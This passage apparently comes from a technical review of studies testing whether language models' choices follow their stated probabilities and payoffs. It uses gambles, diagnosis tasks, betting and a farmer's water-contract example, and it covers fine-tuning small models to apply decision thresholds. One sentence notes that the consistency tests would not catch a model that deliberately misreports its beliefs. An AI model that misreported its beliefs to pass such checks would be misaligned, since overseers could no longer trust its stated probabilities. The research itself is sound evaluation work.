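Researchers can avoid the single-harvest problem by using gambles with known probabilities, because they can then calculate the best action without waiting for an outcome. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between two gambles. They measured how closely each model's choices correlated with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher expected payoff. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's choices vary exactly in line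 with the agent's.

The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers class as conversational models. For the 360 people in the study it was 0.14, partly because the gambles resemble ones that people are known to misjudge.

The conversational models' choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described payoffs as gains or losses. A farmer who asks such a model to choose a crop might get a different recommendation by listing avocados first. These changes barely affected the reasoning models' choices. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain this, since the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the reasoning models, unlike the ordinary version.

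Real decisions seldom come with stated odds, so Ge and colleagues also tested the models with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs in place of the odds. This is closer to the position of the farmer, who has records of past harvests but no official probability of a good one. Every leading model moved away from the ideal agent, the conversational models by a lot and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 by a little. Some of this may be a sensible reading of limited data, because a gamble with a 70% chance of winning can easily win 15 times in 20. The study uses only variations on three pairs of gambles, so it supports the broad contrast between the two kinds of model better than any exact figure.

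*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* makes a more direct comparison. Each model saw a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability of the outcome for a new case and chose an action, given the cost of each kind of error. The researchers varied these costs so that the decision threshold ranged from 10% to 90%. They could then compare the loss from the model's direct choice with the loss from the action implied by its stated probability.

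With no features or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they reasoned first, so a separate calculation could not have improved their choices. The next table shows the results for five features. Losses are percentages of the largest possible loss from a wrong choice, averaged over the nine thresholds.

| Model | Direct choice | Computed from its probability |
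|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 9.3% | 3.1% |

Without reasoning, these three models lost two to four times as much by choosing directly as they did when the action was computed from their probabilities. They could estimate the probability reasonably well but often misapplied the costs, an error that Yamin and colleagues try to remove by training. With reasoning, the gap nearly disappeared. In the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, computing the action was clearly better in 11, direct choice was clearly better in one (Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning), and the other six showed no clear difference.

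The calculation's small remaining advantage with reasoning models may come from the design of the test. The true probability depended on how many features a case had, but the prompt did not mention this rule, so a model could reasonably look only at past cases with exactly the same features. If we score the answers against the frequency among those exact matches, GPT-5.5 with reasoning loses about 0.0% by choosing directly and 0.3% by using the calculation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 0.2% and 1.3%. GPT-5.5 without reasoning still does much better with the calculation, losing 0.6% against 2.4% when it chooses directly. The calculation also had the advantage of using probabilities that were each averaged over five answers to differently ordered tables.

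Asking a reasoning model to choose directly therefore now works about as well as calculating expected utility from its probabilities, when the prompt includes the relevant data and how bad each error would be. For models that answer without reasoning, the calculation is still worth doing, and it takes almost no extra work once the model has given a probability.

When nobody states the utilities, a model asked to choose directly can follow its own attitude to risk. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' choices in an experiment with paid contracts were approximately rational, given the chances of success they reported. Each model's choices fitted a utility function that rose with profit, from which the researchers could estimate the model's risk aversion. A farmer who asks such a model for a decision may get a consistent answer based on the model's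 tolerance for losing money rather than the farmer's.

The newest models in these comparisons for choices like the farmer's, with a market report, vague prospects and no correct probability to check against, are GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024. A current reasoning model would probably multiply price by yield, but it is unknown whether it would also weigh a drought or a temporary shortage better than a forecast and a formula do. Rerunning DeLLMa's problems could no longer settle this, because current models' training data probably include the 2022 harvest and the share prices of December 2023.

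## Whether a model's choices follow the probabilities it states

An expected-utility calculation replaces the model's own choice with one computed from its stated probability, so it discards any information that is reflected in the choice but not in the probability. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of drought in each of ten seasons, but when the farmer asks directly, it recommends the $300 water contract in five of them. Droughts follow in four of those five seasons and in only one of the others. A farmer using the calculation would never buy the contract, because 50% is below the 60% threshold. Following the direct recommendations would have cost $1,500 an acre and prevented $2,000 in losses.

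The recommendations might instead have varied with the order of the options or the wording of the prompt. Neither is evidence about the weather, so leaving them out would not make the calculation worse. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of stated probabilities, choices and outcomes.

### Two tests of a stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use such records to test whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's choices. Their sufficiency test compares cases with the same stated probability. Among these, the choice should not help predict the outcome:

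P(event | stated probability, choice) = P(event | stated probability)

The model in the drought example fails this test. When it forecast a 50% chance of drought, droughts happened 80% of the time if it recommended the contract and 20% of the time if it didn't. A model can pass even if its probabilities are inaccurate. For example, if events it rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time, it still passes as long as that 70% rate is the same whatever it chooses. Recalibration can't fix a failure, because it changes every 50% forecast to the same new number.

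Their monotonicity test checks that choices shift steadily as the stated probability rises. With two actions this is simple: the model should recommend the water contract at least as often when it puts drought at 70% as when it puts it at 60%. With three actions, the share of a middle option such as "defer" can reasonably rise and then fall, so the test has to consider all the actions together. The expected utility of action a depends on the probability p of the event as follows:

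EU(a) = u(a, no event) + p × d(a), where d(a) = u(a, event) − u(a, no event)

A higher p therefore favors actions with a larger d. If q(a | p) is the share of choices that go to action a when the stated probability is p, the average of d, Σ q(a | p) × d(a), must never fall as p rises.

For example, let d be 0 for ruling out a disease, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. At a stated probability of 10%, a model rules the disease out in 90% of cases and defers in the rest, so the average of d is 0.05. At 50%, it defers in 60% of cases, rules the disease out in 20% and diagnoses it in 20%, so the average is 0.5. At 90%, it diagnoses the disease in 90% of cases and defers in the rest, so the average is 0.95. As the stated probability increases, deferring becomes more common and then less common, but the average of d rises throughout.

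Neither test requires knowing the model's utilities. The sufficiency test doesn't use them, and the monotonicity test searches for the values of d that make the choices look most orderly. The model also doesn't have to pick the best action every time. The theory covers any decision maker whose choice frequencies maximize expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on those frequencies, including ones that make random errors or lean towards a default.

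The main restriction is that the utility of an action may depend on the state but not on the description of the case. Otherwise, assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the model chose would explain any choices. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, makes the more general point that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalize any behaviour.

### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to the same conditions as in their study of inferred costs: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the other two sets from probability models built by a paediatrics expert. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. In one conversation, the model gave the probability of the condition. In another, it read the same description and said whether it could make a decision, and what it would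 decide if it had to. The prompts set no costs for errors, so each model applied its own.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, and recalibrated probabilities failed it too. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers trained one program to predict the outcome from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the choice. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the squared error on new cases. A negative number means it made the predictions worse.

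| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9% | 18.4% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Colic | 6.9% | 6.3% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | 1.9% | −0.1% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 4.9% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

The reduction was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. So the failures are real but often small, and depend on the task as much as on the model. For example, DeepSeek R1's stated probabilities left out almost no useful information about diabetes but a good deal about heart disease. A farmer can't assume that a model that passes on medical questions would also pass on questions about drought.

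Llama's probabilities for diabetes also shifted in response to information that was not evidence about the patient. When Yamin and colleagues added a statement that they would score the answers by squared error, the probabilities typically moved by 25 points, compared with about 4 between repeats of the ordinary prompt. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the change was generally about the size of the variation between repeats.

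The monotonicity results were better. The researchers divided the stated probabilities into five groups from low to high and measured the smallest increase in average d between neighbouring groups. In nine combinations, the average clearly rose at every step. Six others were consistent with an average that sometimes stays level but never falls. Only Llama on fever clearly violated monotonicity, with at least one drop of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever values the researchers gave the actions.

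A model's choices can therefore move in the right direction even when its stated probability leaves out relevant information. If the prompt includes the payoffs and the model's direct recommendation contradicts the computed action, the farmer should ask for the probability a few more times before overruling the recommendation. The disagreement may come from the model's own attitude to the payoffs, but it may also reflect something about the season that was left out of the first probability.

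### Whether the beliefs average correctly over subgroups

Yamin and colleagues also checked the probabilities against each other. If x is what the model knows about a patient and z is something it could still learn, such as an age group, then its probabilities should satisfy

P(disease | x) = Σ P(disease | x, z) × P(z | x)

This is the rule that earlier linked the chance of drought to the chance of a poor harvest. The models typically broke it by much more than a conventional statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. No model was consistently best, and those that did well on the tests of choices didn't necessarily do well at following this rule.

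Andrews and Sarkar used Dutch books to measure whether probabilities are consistent with each other. Whether choices are consistent with those probabilities is a separate question, because a person can sincerely act on beliefs that are slightly inconsistent.

### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

The sufficiency test takes a single stated number as the model's belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) instead treats the belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that each answer reflects with some error. If one such number per case can predict the model's answers to many different questions about that case, it is useful to describe the model as having a belief.

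They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, judging from a transcript of a Werewolf game so far whether a player is secretly a werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Each model answered 16 prompts per case. In three, it rated how likely the event was, once as a number, once as one of five phrases and once as one of five ranges. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

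The statistical model links the hidden belief z to each decision:

log-odds(chance of choosing the action) = α + β × log-odds(z)

Each decision prompt has its own α and β. Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, which assumes monotonicity, meaning that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The decision threshold is the value of z at which the model chooses the action half the time, where log-odds(z) = −α/β. The stated probability equals z on average but varies around it.

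They fitted these numbers on some cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, made no noticeable difference.

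For the best models, a single stated probability was almost as informative as all the other answers combined, retaining more than 90% of their advantage over guessing. For example, if the other answers together put 90% of pairs in the right order, the stated probability alone would put more than 86% in the right order. This helps the farmer, because DeLLMa's approach depends on one kind of answer being a fair summary of the rest. With weaker models, the stated probability summarized the model's belief less well, and that belief was less closely related to the model's decisions.

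### The same decision in three wordings

Twelve of the 13 decision prompts stated how strong the evidence had to be, in three wordings that should lead to the same choice. In one set for kidney disease, the model read one of these:

- **Threshold.** Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%.
- **Costs.** Failing to screen a patient with the disease costs four times as much as screening one without it.
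- **Bet.** Accepting the bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

The bet has an expected gain of 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/5. A cost ratio of 4 gives the same threshold, because a ratio of r implies a threshold of 1 / (r + 1). The prompts used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The farmer faces such a bet if the water contract costs only $100 an acre, because it then gains $400 in a drought and loses $100 otherwise.

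Smolin and Wilder estimated the threshold that each model actually applied, and they show the results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra, the strongest of the three, came closest to the stated thresholds, and its thresholds were nearly the same for all three wordings. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording, and were often higher for accepting a bet than for taking the same action described another way.

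That could be an error or aversion to risk, and Smolin and Wilder don't say which. Either way, a weaker model may give different advice to a farmer who describes the water contract as a bet and to a neighbour who describes it as a cost. Having a program apply the payoffs to a stated probability removes this source of variation. The experiment included no threshold above 33.3%, so it doesn't show how well even the best models would apply the 60% threshold of the $300 contract.

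Even for the weaker models, one hidden number partly explained how the answers moved together. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may have degrees of belief that don't correspond to probabilities on the usual scale. If such a model gave one event 30% and another 20%, that would suggest it considers the first more likely, but multiplying a payoff by 0.3 would give the wrong result. Comparing the model's stated probabilities with past outcomes could correct the scale.

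### How the reasoning changes the answer

A model that reasons before it answers can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, without asking for a number. They then copied each piece of reasoning into five new conversations and asked for the probability. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a given case.

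A model's probability also predicted its decisions better when both came after the same reasoning than when they came after different reasoning about the same case. Predictions across different reasoning were still better than guessing, so the belief comes largely from the model and the evidence, and the rest forms while the model writes its reasoning.

A farmer who averages several answers should therefore start each request from the market report, without the model's earlier discussion of it. Suppose half of the variance comes from the reasoning and half from the final step. If the model reasons once and then gives five numbers, their average has 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 60% of the variance of a single answer. If it reasons afresh before each number, the average has only 20%.

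### Bets against the model's own forecast

Other experiments have found much larger gaps between stated probabilities and choices. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models about open questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, such as whether one of three leading AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence by asking for it and, separately, by reading the probabilities it assigned to the answers "T" and "F". Then they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet.

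The best bet depends on both the model's probability and the market price. If the model assigns an event a 60% chance and the market price implies 50%, the model should bet on the event. To maximize its average winnings, it should stake everything it has. To maximize the average logarithm of its wealth, it should stake (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 20%. If the market price implies 80% instead, the model should bet against the event, even though it still assigns the event a 60% chance.

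Most of the models could calculate good bets on artificial problems such as a coin toss. On the real questions, no model bet on the side its stated belief favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more than half the time. When the goal was to maximize the logarithm of wealth, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting would have been. Yet the models mostly chose the same side whichever goal the prompt set, which suggests that their bets followed some consistent pattern other than the one their stated beliefs implied.

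The experiment's design could explain part of the mismatch between the models' bets and their stated probabilities. The models saw the market's probability only after giving their own, and a good forecaster would then move towards the market's. The prompt also described the market as fair, and a model that took this to mean the price was right would have no reason to prefer either side. This isn't a full explanation, because the prompt told the models to bet in line with their beliefs, and random bets would still match those beliefs about half the time. A model could match less often than that if it bet on whichever outcome it thought more likely, because the bet would contradict its stated probability whenever the market gave that outcome a higher probability than the model did.

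In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told the model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that higher confidence always goes with keeping the answer more often, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. GPT-4o was among the most consistent models in this test, although the GPT models did badly at betting.

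The score also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when they used how often repeated answers agreed, but only 0.04 when they used the probabilities of the answer tokens. Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods may measure the model's belief badly or that the model may have no fixed belief to measure, and they think both probably contribute.

### Penalties that change almost nothing

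A model's choices can also fail to respond to the payoffs. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. Under the usual threshold formula, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

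The models kept answering nearly every question at every penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed, so the penalties didn't distort their beliefs, but the models didn't use those beliefs when deciding whether to answer. Adding an instruction to use their confidence in this decision made almost no difference.

The next table compares the models' own decisions with those of a program that applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. The questions are from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and the penalties are 10 or more. A model that answered every question wrong would score close to −1.

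| Model | Its own decisions | Threshold applied by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.85 | −0.17 |

The program did better for all ten models, which supports separating the probability from the decision. But every score in the last column is negative, so a program that always abstained would have done better, with a score of 0. The models were so overconfident that even with a perfect calculation, the program gave too many wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 89% and a calibration error of 0.50, so it was right only about 40% of the time.

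Wang and colleagues suggest either training that penalizes insensitivity to risk or a procedure like DeLLMa that applies the threshold outside the model. (Their paper shares an author with DeLLMa.) Either remedy would require recalibrating the model's probabilities first, at least on questions this hard.

### Sensitivity to expected utility

All of these tests need a stated probability. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, asks instead how closely choices follow some set of beliefs and utilities, which a statistical model infers from the choices themselves. It assumes

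P(choice a) = e^(α × EU(a)) / sum of e^(α × EU) over all the options

The number α is the sensitivity. At 0, the model chooses at random, and as α grows, it picks the option with the highest expected utility more reliably. Suppose utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and one of two options has an expected utility 0.02 higher than the other. The model picks the better option 90% of the time if α = 110 and 74% of the time if α = 52.

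Helzner found roughly those values for GPT-4o on gambles with partly unknown odds, at the lowest and highest temperatures tested. Raising the temperature makes a model's output more random. GPT-4o's sensitivity also fell as temperature rose when it chose between insurance claims to investigate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend on either task, but its insurance result is inconclusive because that experiment could have detected only a very large trend.

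The graded measure improves on declaring a model rational or irrational. A farmer could use it to check whether a change of settings makes a model's choices noisier, but it can't show whether those choices follow the probabilities the model states. Before choosing between gambles, the model wrote a short analysis of each one's odds, but Helzner used these texts only to describe the gambles numerically and estimated the beliefs from the choices. The inferred beliefs are also poorly determined. The statistical model is flexible enough to give each of the 30 claims or gambles its own beliefs, so a language model that dislikes unknown odds can look like a pessimistic one that is sensitive to expected utility. Helzner therefore warns against treating α as a score for how rational a model is.

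### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the models tested. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, three of them small. Smolin and Wilder included GPT-5.6 and found that coherence improved with general ability. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Pal and colleagues tested, came close to the ideal in the choices between gambles described earlier. Those gambles came with stated odds, so the model didn't have to form a belief and then apply it.

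The tests also differ in strictness. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder mostly checked whether a model acts more often when its belief is stronger, and they estimated a separate threshold for each prompt. A model that accepts a bet only above 40%, when it should accept at 20%, can still do well on this measure. It would fail the test used by Pal and colleagues, who compared the model's bet with the exact bet implied by its stated probability. For a farmer who uses a program to compute the action, the order and accuracy of the probabilities matter more than whether the model would have bet correctly.

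Random variation in a model's answers can make it seem to hold two beliefs when it holds only one. Suppose a model believes the chance of drought is 80% in half of all seasons and 20% in the other half, and is correct in both cases. In a quarter of conversations, its reasoning goes wrong and it answers as if it held the other belief. When it states 80%, droughts follow 65% of the time. If it also recommends the water contract in a separate conversation, the figure rises to 74%, and if it recommends against the contract, the figure falls to 50%. The model therefore fails the sufficiency test, even though both answers come from a single belief. The recommendation helps only because it is a second noisy measurement of that belief, and asking for the probability in a few more separate conversations would help in the same way.

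Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and choices in separate conversations, so this kind of variation probably caused some of the failures they found. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test with the belief they inferred from all 16 answers, the most capable models' choices contained little further information about the outcome. This was an easier test, since the 16 answers included the choice. But noise cannot explain every failure. Llama's diabetes probabilities varied little between repeats, yet its choices improved the predictions by 30%, so averaging more of its stated probabilities would not have recovered the missing information.

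Whether a model's choices follow its stated probabilities also depends on the setting. Models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues ignored the penalties for wrong answers, while GPT-5.4 closely followed the stated penalties for errors in the triage study. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, models that could accept or decline paid contracts also chose roughly in line with their reported chances of success. Wang and colleagues suspect that models generally tend to answer whatever the prompt asks. This tendency would distort choices badly when the alternative is to stay silent, but less so when it is another ordinary option, such as grapes instead of avocados.

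### What a pass would leave open

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both of their tests exactly when some approximately rational decision maker with the stated beliefs would behave the same way. The model may still work differently inside. They compare a pass to a failed attempt to disprove the stated belief, and point out that the tests would not catch a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs. Passing the sufficiency test alone is even weaker evidence, because a model that states random probabilities and makes unrelated random choices also passes it.

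Passing such a test doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate either. The tests by Yamin and colleagues and by Smolin and Wilder cover only a single yes-or-no event and a single decision, while DeLLMa's farming forecasts cover 16 factors at once. A probability that summarizes a model's information about drought may still omit its information about how drought affects prices.

The farmer could not run the sufficiency test, which needs outcomes from far more seasons than anyone has, but the other checks don't need outcomes. The farmer can write descriptions of 30 imaginary seasons, from very wet to very dry, and ask the model for the chance of drought in one conversation and a recommendation about the $300 contract in another. The recommendations should change from no to yes at a stated probability of about 60%. If they change at 80%, the model is applying different payoffs from the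 farmer's, and a program should apply the farmer's payoffs instead. If they don't change at a clear point, the farmer should find out why before relying on the recommendations or the probabilities.

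## Training models to keep their beliefs and apply the payoffs

A developer can train the model to apply the payoffs itself instead of leaving them to a program. Yamin and colleagues tried this in the study that supplied the formula for the decision threshold. They worked with small models, which an organization may need if its data can't leave its own computers or if each answer has to be fast and cheap.

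Suppose a small model puts the chance of drought at 50%. The farmer then describes the $300 water contract, which is worth buying if the chance of drought is above 60%, and asks for a probability and a recommendation together. If the model answers 70% and recommends buying, the recommendation follows from the new probability, but the model changed that probability without new evidence about the weather. If it repeats 50% and recommends buying, it has kept its belief but misapplied the payoffs. Both errors lead to the same advice, so counting bad recommendations can't distinguish them.

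### Measuring the two errors

Belief distortion is a change in a model's stated probability when only the payoffs have changed. To measure it, Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability five times in conversations that mentioned no actions or payoffs, and averaged the answers into a reference belief, p_E. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make, and asked for a probability, p′, along with the action. Then:

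belief distortion error = average of |p′ − p_E|

The absolute value removes the direction of the change, so the measure doesn't show whether high stakes push probabilities up or down.

Some difference would appear even if the payoffs had no effect, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The researchers therefore asked the same questions repeatedly to measure this variation. If σ_C is the spread of the probabilities stated with a decision and σ_A the spread of those stated without one, noise alone would produce an average difference of about

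floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

The 5 is there because the reference belief averages five answers. If both spreads are 10 percentage points, the floor is 0.80 × √(100 + 20) = 8.7 points. The squares of independent variations add, so the researchers subtract the square of the floor from the square of the measured error. A measured error of 20 points leaves an excess of √(20² − 8.7²) = 18 points. The correction is approximate because it assumes the noise follows a bell curve, but in short answers about half of the repeated probabilities were identical.

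Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability stated in the same answer. A model that changes its probability from 50% to 70% and recommends the water contract makes no error on this measure, so the researchers also report the change in probability. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that many different beliefs lead to the same action, so a good choice doesn't show that the model had a sensible belief or used it.

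### One decision in eight wordings

Yamin and colleagues created the 200 cases by turning ten records from each of 20 public datasets into short descriptions. The datasets cover subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and hospital readmissions. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and passed none of four courses in the first semester or five in the second. The model has to estimate the chance that the student will drop out, then choose whether to provide academic support.

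In one version, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000. The model should therefore provide support when it puts the chance of dropping out above 100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%. At 80%, the expected cost is 0.2 × 100 = 20 with support and 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 without it, so the model should provide support. At 5%, the expected cost is 95 with support and 50 without it, so the model should hold back.

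Each case appeared with five pairs of costs, which gave thresholds of 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% and 90.9%. At the lowest and highest of these, DeLLMa's six labels could never change the decision, but these models gave their probabilities as numbers. The prompts never stated the threshold. They described the payoffs in eight ways, which fall into four classes. For the 9.1% threshold, the wordings were equivalent to these:

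| Class | One wording | The other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Pay 100 to intervene and avoid a loss of 1,100 | Pay 100 for insurance that pays out 1,100 |
| Bets | Stake 100 to win 1,000 | Buy a contract for 100 that can earn a profit of 1,000 |
| Certain or uncertain payment | Take a flat fee of 100, or 1,100 only if the event happens | Sell for 100 today, or hold out for 1,100 if the event happens |
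| Ratios | Missing the event costs 10 times as much as acting needlessly | Acting correctly earns 10 times as much as holding back correctly |

Combining the 200 cases, five cost pairs and eight wordings, with two answers to each prompt, gave 16,000 decision prompts for each style of prompting. The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (5 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2 to 9 billion).

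### What the models did without training

When the prompt let the models answer with only a probability and an action, each model's action contradicted the probability it gave between a quarter and half of the time. Choosing actions at random would contradict it about half the time. The larger models were barely better than the smaller ones.

Asking the models to reason step by step about the evidence and then compare expected values greatly reduced the decision error for Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B, to between 5% and 8%. The other three models still made errors on 15% to 50% of decisions, even when the prompt included worked examples of the calculation.

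Reasoning did less to keep the beliefs stable. With short answers, introducing payoffs moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than noise alone would. With reasoning or worked examples, the shift beyond noise was 10 to 27 points. A shift of 16 points can raise a 5% chance of dropping out to 21%, which is enough to reverse the decision at two of the five thresholds.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues on penalties for wrong answers, by contrast, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, even for a small model, Gemma 3n E4B. Those models judged their own answers to exam questions, while Yamin's models forecast an event whose consequences the prompt described. Payoffs may distort one kind of judgment more than the other, so a developer should measure distortion on the kind of question the model will face.

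### Teaching a model to follow its own belief

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the answers it should give. Here, each example paired the model's reference belief with the action that belief implies. If a model's five answers about the student average 80%, the correct answer is "80%, intervene" when the threshold is 9.1% and "80%, hold" when it is 90.9%. The examples did not include whether the student had actually dropped out.

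Yamin and colleagues trained one version of each model to give only the probability and action, and another to reason first. For the reasoning version, they took the model's own explanation from the one of its five answers that was closest to the average, then added a correct calculation with the payoffs. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of extra ones, which needed only one graphics processor per run.

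To test whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers kept five subjects, including wildfires and heart disease, out of the training data. Each training run also left out two of the eight wordings. In some runs the two came from different classes, so the model had seen a similar wording for each. In others they came from the same class, so the model had not seen that type of payoff in training.

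Training on short answers reduced both errors for every model, on familiar and unfamiliar material alike. The excess distortion fell from 16 to 24 points to between 2 and 12. But the two skills transferred differently:

| Error after short-answer training | On new subjects | On new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that contradict the stated belief | At most 3 points more frequent than on familiar subjects | 16% to 43% of decisions when the whole class was new |
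| Excess belief distortion | Two to three times as large as on familiar subjects | At most 2 points larger |

This pattern makes sense because a new subject changes what the model has to estimate but not the calculation. A model trained on insurance decisions about students can apply the same rule to insurance decisions about wildfires, although it hasn't practiced giving steady probabilities for wildfires. New wording changes the calculation, so if the decision involves a flat fee instead of an insurance premium, the model has to work out again which amounts to compare.

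Models trained to reason made the fewest decision errors overall. On familiar wordings, Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases. But when a whole class of wordings was new, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse than they had with a step-by-step prompt and no training. Training to reason also reduced belief distortion little or not at all in Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B. A developer who can't predict how users will describe their payoffs may therefore be better off prompting a capable small model than training it.

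### When a payoff is missing

If a model always returns an action, users may not notice that the prompt lacks the information needed to choose one. In a second set of prompts, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the items with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the student example, the prompt says that the intervention takes about 45 minutes instead of giving the cost of unnecessary support. The model had to give a probability and report whether the first cost, the second, both or neither was missing. It was supposed to choose an action only if neither cost was missing.

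With short answers, the untrained models gave the right report for only 11% to 43% of items. A model that always reported complete information would score 50%, because half of the items were complete. Yamin and colleagues' conclusion that the models rarely detect a missing cost therefore can't fully explain these scores. The model that scored 11% was right about at most 22% of the complete items, so it must often have reported a gap that wasn't there or failed to give a usable answer.

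Short-answer training raised the score to 85% for Gemma E2B and to at least 93% for the other five models. Those models still misapplied the payoffs on 12% to 27% of complete items. Training one model both to look for gaps and to reason through the decision usually made its decisions worse.

The researchers therefore combined two trained models. The first gives short answers and checks whether the payoffs are complete. If any are missing, its report is the final answer. Otherwise, the case goes to a second model, trained only on complete decisions, which reasons about the evidence and payoffs without seeing the first model's probability. The last column of the table gives the share of items with the right report and, if the payoffs were complete, an action consistent with the stated belief.

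| System | Right report on missing payoffs | Payoffs misapplied on complete items | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, short answers | 11–43% | 25–50% in the earlier test | At most 30% |
| One model trained on short answers | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| One model trained to reason | 59–93% | 9–50% | Lower than with short answers for every model |
| Two trained models | 85–99.7% | 2–18% of the cases passed on | 88–99% for five of the six pairs |

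For the remaining pair, based on Gemma E2B, the combined system scored within two points of the single short-answer model. Splitting the tasks between two models helped because a different kind of training worked better for each task.

The scoring treats any missing cost as a reason not to decide, which is stricter than a sensible adviser would be. If the chance of dropping out is 80% and a missed dropout costs 1,000, support is worthwhile unless an unnecessary session costs more than 0.8 × 1,000 / 0.2 = 4,000. The supposedly irrelevant sentence gives the length of a session as 45 minutes, and few universities would put the cost of that close to 4,000. A more useful answer would be "intervene unless unnecessary support costs more than 4,000", because the user can judge whether the missing cost is above that threshold.

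Larger models have trouble with missing information too. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on questions that lacked a necessary fact. The models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of them. Their written reasoning showed that they sometimes identified the gap and answered anyway. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, one version of Qwen3 identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%.

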